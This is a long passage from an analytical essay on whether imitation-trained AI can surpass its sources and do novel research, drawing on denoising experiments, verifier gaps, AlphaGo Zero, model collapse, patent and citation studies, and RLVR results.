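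At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though in one passage of the paper the first model's rating is closer to 1450. The models surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many of the blunders.

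The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes them. Consistent with this, they found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. Three models are weak evidence for a general rule, and all of these ratings are far below master level. But the failure matters for research because the best scientists may be limited mostly by things that none of them know, which a vote among them cannot supply.

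Abreu and colleagues tested denoising in a world of invented facts. They kept the structure of a real database but replaced its contents with about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, linked by 54,500 facts. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and the rest wrong at random, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only close to 20% at temperature 1. It could outperform the experts at temperature zero because about 20 of them agreed on the true answer to each question, while the other 80 were spread over many false ones.

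### Selection among specialists

Real errors often have a common cause, such as a popular misconception, so a vote may simply confirm them. A model can still do better than each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Let *g*(*a*|*x*) be the probability that a text on topic *x* came from expert *a*, and let *r*ₓ(*a*) be that expert's expected reward on the topic. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires

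E[(*r*ₓ(*a*) − *r*ₓ(*b*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0,

where E is the average over test topics. On average, whoever knows more about a topic must also write more about it.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. Both score 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. If each writes half the text on both subjects, a model trained on that text also scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, even at temperature 1. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote more on both, the condition would hold, but a model sampling at temperature 1 would still do worse than the lawyer.

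Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional world into 5,000 areas of expertise. Experts who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts wrote mainly about their own areas, and with enough such experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about things they did not know.

Selection can produce a model with expertise in many fields, but a model that samples from the mixture does no better on any one question than the best source on that question. The requirement that knowledgeable people write the most is also harder to meet at the frontier of research, where nobody yet knows who is right.

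### Joining facts that no single source held

The third route, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, is the closest to recombination. Suppose one expert knows that the fictional Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step examples that each lay within one expert's knowledge. They then asked it thousands of two-step questions that no single expert could answer.

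The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the two-step questions that crossed areas of expertise. A shortcut based on which answers were most common would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact first, a technique called chain of thought, raised the score to over 60%.

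In theory, a learner that prefers simple solutions should learn the general rule once the rule takes less storage than a list of all the two-step answers. This happens when the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed overhead for learning to combine them. There were 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so unless that overhead was very large, the real model fell well short of the ideal learner. Patel had asked why models that had memorised so much did not make connections, and this experiment reproduces his puzzle on a small scale by showing that a model can have both facts and still fail to combine them.

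Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate fact turns generalization back into selection, because some expert could have answered each step. An imitator could then, in principle, produce a long argument made of known steps, though errors build up. If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of 20 steps is entirely correct only 36% of the time. The test questions also specified which two relations to join, whereas a researcher must work out which of many possible connections are worth making.

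Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three routes covers skill discovery, their term for acquiring an ability that no source had. Conceptual invention would be a form of skill discovery. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that denoising is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

### The gap between generating and checking

A model can learn from more than its sources if a verifier can tell good answers from bad ones more reliably than the model can produce good ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting improvement the generation-verification gap, defined as the average score of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average score before.

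Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 36 points over the model's original 30%. A verifier that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would produce no gap. If the model trains on the accepted answers and learns to reproduce them, its accuracy rises by roughly the size of the gap.

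Song and colleagues had base models from 2023 and 2024 check their own answers, and measured how much filtering by those checks raised accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing, but the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the computing power used in training. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, but smaller versions gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gain was under one percentage point at every size, presumably because a model that cannot recall a fact cannot check it either.

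The trivia result needs qualifying. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models, which learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. This gap opened early in training and usually closed with more exposure, so a single test can miss it. The newer systems GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could likewise confirm some older basketball scores and share prices that they could not recall.

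Davidson and colleagues separate this factual gap from a computational one, as in sudoku, and an aesthetic one, as when a reader recognises great prose but cannot write it. Judging whether a research idea is promising is probably an aesthetic judgement. Language models can rate a stronger model's work above their own, but nobody can measure aesthetic judgements as objectively as the other two kinds. The critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop would have to judge ideas without such an objective measure.

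Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that sampling from a model creates no new information, yet reinforcement learning on its answers still helps. The best-supported explanation they tested was that a verifier is often simpler to learn than a generator, and that it narrows the search to generators whose answers pass. A majority vote can serve as the verifier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model's most common answer was more accurate than a typical single answer on three test sets, so the model can train towards it. On questions where the majority is wrong, though, such training would reinforce the mistake.

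In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) prove that adding a reward can succeed where imitation alone fails. The task is to tell whether a string of, say, 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some demonstrations show the steps bit by bit, and others give only the answer. A model easily learns the step-by-step method but cannot in practice learn to give the answer directly, so it guesses when it skips the steps.

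When 25% of the demonstrations show the working, the imitator works through the string a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise, so at temperature 1 it is right 62.5% of the time. At temperature zero it always guesses and is right half the time. The majority vote does harm here because most of the sources demonstrate something the model cannot learn from. Rewarding correct answers fixes this by keeping all the worked answers but only half the guesses. Worked answers are 25% of all the model's answers but 40% of the rewarded ones. If the model then copies the rewarded answers, that 40% rises to 57% in the next round and 73% in the one after. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100% after a small amount of reinforcement learning, whereas a model trained only by imitation was still guessing after about ten million examples.

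The training data already contained the correct method, so the reward made a rare skill more common rather than producing a new one. Training experiments are needed to determine whether RLVR takes large language models beyond what their base models could do.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known case of a machine surpassing human knowledge involved no imitation of humans. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that human data might "impose a ceiling" on systems trained with it. They built a Go program that started from the rules and random play. Given a position, its neural network assigned each move a probability and estimated who would win. A search then explored 1,600 continuations and usually found a stronger move than the network alone. After each game, the rules determined the winner. The network trained on the search's choices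 and the result, which made the next search stronger.

The difference between the network alone and the network with search resembles a generation-verification gap. In the final version, the network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

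Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. This network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer variations unknown to professionals. Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" in their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*.

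An earlier program, AlphaGo Master, is more relevant to language models. It used essentially the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and hand-designed features. Starting from human play did not keep it at a human level, since it beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero later defeated it 89–11, so the human data may have held it back somewhat, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

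Every new corner sequence AlphaGo Zero found is a combination of legal moves. If moves count as the parts being recombined, it became superhuman entirely by recombination, without inventing any concepts. This is possible in Go because the rules fix the parts in advance and any finished game can be scored correctly and almost instantly. AI research has no fixed list of parts, and its tests take far more time and computation.

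### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can make it worse if nothing checks that output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models learns from data the previous one produced, and the models' output gradually becomes less like the original data. Rare content disappears first. If a technique appears in one document out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that faithfully copies that sample cannot recover it. In the simplest mathematical case, the process ends with a model that always produces the same output.

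Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a language model of 125 million parameters. They trained the first generation on Wikipedia articles and each later generation on text from its predecessor. Predictions of real text got worse over the generations, but the damage was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which other researchers kept the errors bounded by accumulating data across generations instead of replacing it.

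Collapse and denoising both remove minority answers. This raises accuracy when the minority is wrong, but it also removes the unusual ideas that a search for new combinations might need. Song and colleagues saw both effects when they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had checked themselves. Accuracy improved for two or three rounds and then levelled off, while the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed fell.

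Yi and colleagues show that an outside verifier can turn collapse into improvement, up to a limit. In their mathematical model, the verifier only accepts or rejects examples, based on its estimate of the truth. Each round of training moves the trained model closer to that estimate. If the estimate is correct, the model converges to the truth. If it is slightly off, the model improves at first, then stalls or gets worse as it takes on the verifier's error.

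An experiment with handwritten digits followed this pattern. The generator started from 500 real images, and the verifier had learned from 60,000. After 40 rounds of training on the best-rated 10% of its own output, the generator had an error score of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without a verifier, training on its own output made the generator much worse. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse.

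### How much of the ceiling survives

An imitator can sometimes surpass the people it learned from. It cannot when its sources are evenly mixed and it samples answers in the proportions it learned, but users of language models can change how the model samples with one setting. The demonstrated ways for a model to surpass its sources either select answers that some of the sources already had or combine known facts in a pattern the model has practised. A system limited to imitation could plausibly be broader and more consistent than any living researcher, which would be useful, but no theoretical result shows that it would find methods the whole field lacks.

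With reinforcement learning, the limit depends mostly on the verifier and on whether the model ever happens to produce something worth rewarding. The accuracy of the people who wrote the training data matters less, since even rare good examples can be enough. For automated AI research, the most trustworthy verifier is a full-scale experiment, which is expensive, so laboratories have an incentive to use small models, benchmark scores or another model's opinion instead. If the result of Yi and colleagues also holds for automated research, a system trained for a long time against a cheap substitute will end up with the substitute's errors, even if its early progress is real.

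## Historical records of how new science and technology arose

In even the most favourable results from learning theory, an imitator only picks among known answers or joins known facts. How much this limits it depends on how much of research consists of joining known things. If nearly all past discoveries recombined existing knowledge, a machine that could only recombine might still do most of a scientist's work. The largest relevant records are patents and the bibliographies of scientific papers.

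### New codes and new combinations in patents

The US patent office gives every patent at least one code for the technology that makes it new. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring and testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, treated each code as a part. They used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to compare how fast new parts and new combinations arrived. They illustrate the method with five patents:

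| Patent | Codes | New codes | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes |
| 2 | A, B | B | yes |
| 3 | A, B | none | no |
| 4 | C, D, E | C, D, E | yes |
| 5 | E | none | yes |

Patent 5 adds a new combination because a code that appears alone also counts as one. Four of the five patents, or 80%, add a new combination. In the real record, about 60% of patents did so, and that share held steady for two centuries. The other 40% reused an earlier patent's set of codes, as improvements to existing inventions often do.

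The total number of codes grew in step with patents until about 1870, reached roughly 150,000 in the late nineteenth century and has since risen only slowly, to about 161,000. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

Inventors are nowhere near running out of combinations. The codes form about 13 billion pairs, so even if each of the roughly 10 million US patents had used a different pair, inventors would have tried less than 0.1% of them. Most of the untried pairs are presumably worthless, like Youn and colleagues' examples of exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes. This fits Weitzman's conclusion that growth depends less on the supply of ideas than on the capacity to process them.

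Inventors also tend to stay close to what they know. Before 1930, about half of patents with several codes had all their codes from one main class. That share fell to about 30% after the Second World War and has since returned to about half. Narrow combinations can still be important. The patent for recombinant DNA, a founding technique of biotechnology, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class.

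In a 2011 working paper, Van der Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky sorted patents into four groups by the newness of their technologies and found that wholly original patents played a very limited role. Strumsky and Lobo (2015), in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, examined the same contrast between combining technologies and originating them. But the working paper also found that reuse had been rising steadily and had recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new patents. This is hard to reconcile with the constant 60% reported by Youn and colleagues, though they fitted a single line to cumulative totals, which could hide a moderate change in recent decades.

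A more serious objection is that when the patent office creates a code, examiners also assign it to older patents that fit. If a code created in 1990 fits a patent from 1860, the technology appears to date from 1860. Counting today's codes therefore makes new parts look more common in the past, and less common recently, than they seemed at the time.

Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, measured this effect for the main classes, which are much broader than the codes. Archival records show that the patent office added about two and a half classes a year throughout, and that every class in use in 2015 was created after 1899. Judged by today's classes, however, most categories appear to date from the nineteenth century, with few added since. Of the patents granted in 1976, 40% are now in a different main class. The office also did not create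 classes only to mark new technologies, and its increase from 22 to 36 classes in 1868 was partly meant to divide the work among its examiners.

Strumsky and Lobo (2019) partly answer this objection in *Sources of inventive novelty*. They repeated the analysis with the classification system that replaced the old one in 2013, which follows a different logic, and again found that inventions with previously unseen technologies were very rare. The result therefore does not depend on one particular system, but examiners also applied the newer system to old patents in hindsight, as they had with the old one.

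This objection rules out the claim that new parts have almost stopped arriving, but new classes did become rarer per patent. Even by the historical count, the number of classes grew linearly while the number of patents grew roughly exponentially. Lafond and Kim also found that patents that examiners later reclassified drew more citations than those they didn't, which may mean that the most important inventions fit existing categories worst.

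### Unusual combinations in scientific papers

For papers, the closest thing to a patent code is a reference. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, took 17.9 million papers from the Web of Science database and recorded which journals each paper cited together. To find out how often each pair would occur by chance, they used a computer to shuffle the citations repeatedly while keeping the number to and from each paper the same. The score for a pair of journals is

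*z* = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

Suppose papers published in one year cite two journals together 60 times, and the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Then *z* = (60 − 100)/20 = −2, so the pair is unusual. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

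Each paper cites many pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarized its pair scores with two numbers, the median and the 10th percentile. The median shows how conventional most of the bibliography is. If the 10th percentile is below zero, the paper has a noticeable share of unusual pairs. A paper is a hit if it ranks in the top 5% for citations after eight years.

| Bulk of the bibliography | Unusual pairs? | Hits per 100 papers |
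|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | yes | 9.11 |
| More conventional half | no | 5.82 |
| Less conventional half | yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional half | no | 2.05 |

The most successful papers thus added a few odd pairings to a very familiar base. Success peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. Papers with unusual pairs and a less familiar base did about as well as the average paper, and even these were not very unusual overall, since fewer than 4% of all papers had a median below zero. This counts somewhat against Gwern's proposal to draw two concepts at random, because a random draw supplies the odd pairing without the familiar base, which the system would have to build afterwards.

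Bibliographies record how scientists present their ideas, which may differ from how they reached them. As Uzzi and colleagues point out, Newton used accepted geometry to present his laws of gravitation, although his new calculus had been important in developing them. A measure like theirs would have rated the *Principia* as conventional and missed the conceptual invention behind it.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, compared each paper with a prediction instead of with chance. Their data covered 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They analysed a paper's keywords, which stand for its content, separately from the journals it cites, which stand for the fields it draws on. From earlier years, their model learns a popularity *r*ᵢ for each item and the probability *θ*ᵢ𝑑 that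 the item belongs to hidden topic *d*. The number of papers it expects with a given combination is

(the sum over topics of the product of the items' *θ*ᵢ𝑑) × (the product of their *r*ᵢ).

In an example with two topics and three equally popular keywords, the first keyword has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two topics, the second 0.8 and 0.2, and the third 0.1 and 0.9. Combining the first and second keywords gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while combining the first and third gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Under the model, papers that combine the first and third keywords should be about a quarter as common as papers that combine the first and second, so such a paper is more surprising.

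The model ranked a real combination of keywords above a random one 98% of the time in biomedicine and 97% in physics, and it did the same for combinations of patent codes 95% of the time. Most research evidently stays close to earlier research. But the model is much less useful for predicting what will come next than these figures suggest, because there are so many possible combinations. The patents used about 158,000 codes, which form 12.5 billion pairs. If the model did equally well on pairs, a real pair would still rank below about 600 million random ones on average.

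The papers with the lowest probability under the model were the most likely to be highly cited. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising mix of fields were about four times as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% for citations. Papers with the most surprising content, measured by keywords, were about twice as likely, and papers with both were about five times as likely. The two kinds of surprise were almost unrelated. For example, one of the 15 most cited papers of all time, which introduced a program for searching protein and DNA databases, ranked in the 97th percentile for its mix of fields but only in the 15th for its content. Unlike highly cited papers, papers that won Nobel prizes had a less surprising mix of fields than average, though their content was surprising.

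Hits were especially common when scientists published in a field far from their own. The most surprising of these "expeditions" were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and they predicted success better than a varied career or a mixed team did. A language model trained on every field could easily work across distant fields in this way. But Shi and Evans could only study expeditions that ended in a publication, a limitation they acknowledge. Nobody knows how many outsiders tried and failed, so these data can't show what share of combinations is worth keeping.

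Shi and Evans also concede that a list of keywords leaves out how a paper combines them. Two papers can share every keyword even if only one contains a discovery.

### Thagard's 200 cases and the problem of hindsight

Every patent has codes and nearly every paper has references, so neither kind of record can reveal a discovery that was not a combination. The philosopher Paul Thagard looked for one directly in *The Cognitive Science of Science* (2012). He took 100 discoveries and 100 inventions from popular books that list the greatest of each. For each case, he asked which mental representations the discoverer or inventor had combined and coded their type, such as verbal or visual. Simonton (2021) reports in *Scientific Creativity* that all 200 broke down into combinations.

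Thagard chose the parts of each discovery after he knew the result, which makes his test of whether discoveries are combinations of representations very hard to fail. Simonton also interprets Einstein's special theory of relativity as such a combination, and says the same of the discoveries Boden calls transformational.

Thagard's claim is compatible with discoveries that nobody could have made from existing knowledge alone, because a mental representation can be of something the scientist has just seen for the first time.

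Simonton accepts that people usually state the combinatorial view too loosely to explain anything. He proposes to score the creativity of a combination as

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*),

where *p* is how readily the scientist thinks of it, *u* is how useful it turns out to be and *v* is how well the scientist knew that beforehand. With *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5, the score is 0.32. A standard method for solving an equation scores close to zero, because an expert thinks of it at once and already knows that it works. This separates creative combinations from routine ones. It doesn't answer the objection about hindsight, since it takes for granted that both are combinations.

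A better answer is to specify the parts before the discovery. Shi and Evans did this for millions of papers by training their model only on data from earlier years. For a single discovery, the equivalent is to publish the combination before testing it.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, did this with a medical hypothesis that he had assembled entirely from other people's papers. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. The reasoning went as follows:

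1. Papers on fish oil reported that eating it made blood less viscous. It also made platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, less likely to clump, and it made blood vessels less prone to constrict.
2. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients tended to have viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that constricted too readily.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's syndrome.
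4. Swanson searched the medical literature for anyone who had already drawn this conclusion and found nobody.

Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial of 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's syndrome on its own, but it did not help those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

Swanson named in print both the existing findings he combined and the conclusion he drew from them before anyone ran the trial, so his example does not depend on hindsight. The example also closely resembles the medical discovery in Patel's question to Amodei.

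The three shared factors made the hypothesis stronger than one would have. If each published link holds for a given patient with a probability of 80%, a single route from fish oil to relief, which has two links, has a 64% chance of working. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. The routes overlap in a real body, so the figure would be lower, and only a trial could show whether fish oil helps patients.

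Swanson found the connection largely by accident, but he then searched for others deliberately. In 1988 he published eleven neglected connections between magnesium and migraine, and he later developed search software with the researcher Neil Smalheiser. This approach is hard to scale because almost any two medical topics have some factor in common. A computer can list millions of these indirect connections, but each trial takes patients, money and months or years.

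### Parts that come from observation

Swanson needed no laboratory to make his argument, but nobody could have made it before the researchers he cited had measured the blood of Raynaud's patients and of people who ate fish oil.

*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) describes inventions that begin when a phenomenon, usually a newly discovered one, suggests a use. For example, Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 when he noticed a screen glowing near a covered electrical tube, and within months doctors were using them to look at broken bones. The medical use combined an old problem with a phenomenon that no earlier document described, so even a system that perfectly recombined the contents of every book printed before 1895 would have lacked one of the parts.

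Röntgen's tube and screen were combinations of known parts, but what they did was new information. Arthur also describes the work after the first idea as a long chain of problems and sub-problems, partly conceptual and partly experimental, so experiments supply information throughout.

This objection applies to systems that only read, but less so to automated AI research, where a system can train a model and observe what it does. The number of new observations depends on how many experiments the laboratory can afford.

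### The parts of the transformer

Patel argues that deep learning has advanced without much new theory. His example of progress by connecting existing ideas is the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced it in June 2017. Patel relays a claim by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented it two years sooner. Douglas has not finished his blog post arguing this, but publication dates allow a rough check.

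Earlier translation programs used recurrent networks, which processed one word at a time and kept a running summary. Attention lets the network draw on all the words and give each a weight. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 88% and 12%, and the network mixes the information stored for them in those proportions. The transformer uses attention throughout, with no recurrent network, so during training it can process all the words of a sentence at once, which suits modern chips.

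The table gives a well-known early appearance of each main part.

| Part | Date |
|---|---|
| One network to read a sentence and another to write the translation | June 2014 |
| Attention from the second network to the first | September 2014 |
| Signals that mark each word's position | March 2015 |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | December 2015 |
| Attention among the words of a single text | January 2016 |
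| Attention without a recurrent network, for comparing two sentences | June 2016 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps signals within a steady range | July 2016 |

By these dates, the full set of parts had been in print for only 11 months when the transformer appeared. In June 2015, more than half of the parts did not yet exist, though two of the missing ones had rough substitutes. Highway networks (May 2015) also let signals bypass layers, and batch normalisation (February 2015) also steadied the signals. A team working in mid-2015 would have had to adapt these and invent attention within a text on its own. Good researchers could have done that, so Douglas may be right, but they would have had to do more than assemble published parts. The evidence better supports a delay of about one year.

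The transformer is about as clear a case of recombination as machine learning offers, because the 2017 paper added few parts of its own. The main one, multi-head attention, runs several sets of attention weights side by side. In the paper's tests, a version with a single set scored 0.9 points lower on a standard 100-point scale for translation, a real but modest loss. Even this part had a precedent in a 2014 design with several "heads" for reading from memory.

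Hindsight also makes the Transformer look easier to find than it was. Choosing seven parts from 100 known techniques gives about 16 billion possible sets. Nobody could have tried them one by one, since the smaller of the two main models in the 2017 paper took 12 hours to train on eight of the best chips then available. A list of parts also leaves out the boldest step, which was to remove the recurrent network. The inventors did have earlier work to guide them. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, had co-written the June 2016 paper on attention without recurrence. As Patel notes, many researchers had by then recognised that attention could make training more parallel.

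### Recombination in the rest of machine learning

CHIMERA (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) is a dataset of more than 28,000 examples of recombination that a language model extracted from the abstracts of AI papers. It separates blends, in which researchers join two ideas, from inspirations, in which they borrow an idea from elsewhere for a new purpose. The dataset is useful for studying where researchers in each area borrow ideas from, but it can't show what share of progress came from recombination, because it includes only papers whose abstracts describe recombination.

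In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract short statements of method from 16,068 papers about language models. They then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms", as a step towards predicting new combinations. The average paper contains 3.38 atoms. The 273 atoms can form about 3.35 million sets of three, roughly 200 for every paper in the collection.

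A vocabulary this small makes the field look thoroughly combinatorial, but the procedure guarantees part of that result. An atom has to recur across papers, so an idea found in only one paper gets no atom of its own until other papers use it. Artiles and colleagues also left out experimental results, reasoning that they can't be meaningfully recombined. This suits their purpose, but it removes new observations that might have served as parts.

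Neither dataset shows which combinations mattered. To find out, researchers have tried to trace how training came to need less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, then looked for the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the same period. When they removed individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and innovations they had not tested seemed to add less than another tenfold. When they varied the scale, they found that the transformer's advantage over the recurrent network it replaced grew with computing power. With this included,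 they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it due to the switch to the transformer.

So a single combination contributed more than all the others together, and small experiments would have greatly underestimated its value. This is a problem for an automated laboratory, which can test many combinations at small scale but only a few at large scale. The combinations it most needs to find may look ordinary until it tests them at large scale.

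In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement in imitation training than better designs did. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, because the comparison starts two years after the transformer appeared.

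The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate synthetic text. Patel stresses that machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else, which makes it a plausible target for automation. Much of it also looks like recombination, such as using one language model to grade or rewrite another's training text. But the study covers only released data, and the leading laboratories keep most of theirs private.

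## Training experiments on whether models learn to combine skills

If much of the progress in machine learning came from combining existing ideas, it matters whether training can make a model better at combining them. Historical records can't answer this question because nobody controlled what past researchers knew. In a training experiment, researchers can choose which skills a model starts with, reward it for correct answers, and test it on problems that require several of those skills. These experiments have produced conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a new ability.

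### Pass@k and the base model

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, it shows which problems a model can solve at all, given a verifier to pick out the right answer.

Training can raise pass@1 and still lower pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RLVR, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

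| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 49% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The RLVR version is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but from nine attempts onwards the base model is ahead.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models with RLVR did better on a single attempt, but the versions without it overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version at *k* = 128.

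A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. They looked at 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one solution had correct reasoning. On coding problems, a program has to pass a series of tests, so lucky guesses are very unlikely.

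Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already produce, but that the model gains no fundamentally new ways of reasoning and loses some old ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend what the model could solve. They limited their conclusion to the RLVR methods of the time and suggested that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might achieve more.

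This supports the ceiling argument's premise that RLVR only selects among things the base model can already do. But solving a problem once in 128 attempts is a weak ability, and the difference between rare and reliable success grows with task length.

### More reliable steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR creates new capabilities even if it teaches a model no new knowledge. If errors are independent, a model's chance of solving a problem is the product of its chances of getting each step right. Raising its success rate on each step of a five-step problem from 30% to 70% therefore raises its success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to 16.8%. They treat a problem as out of reach below a success rate of about 2.3% and as solvable from 12.5%, so by their definition the model has gained a capability just by doing each step better.

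The same model might not have gained anything by the standard of Yue and colleagues. With a 0.24% success rate per attempt, the base model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether the capability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

As tasks get longer, a less reliable model soon needs an impractical number of attempts to match a more reliable one. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task 0.5% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the first model could match the second's success rate in about 180 attempts. On a 200-step task, the second model succeeds 13% of the time and the first about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so the first would need about 200 million attempts to match the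 second.

A long research project could easily have 200 steps, and checking each attempt might require an experiment. RLVR could therefore turn a useless research system into a useful one without teaching it any new kind of step. The calculation is rough, because a system that corrects its mistakes will do better than the product indicates. If the system misunderstands the task in the same way every time, extra attempts won't help.

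Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four artificial symbolic systems, one of them with the mathematical structure of a Rubik's cube. The models trained only on single operations, in which they were given a system's rules and asked to combine two elements. They were then tested on problems that required two to five operations in a row. Their success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made some individual skills worse, because it rewards average performance and a model can raise its average while getting worse at particular problems.

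### Training on single skills or on combinations

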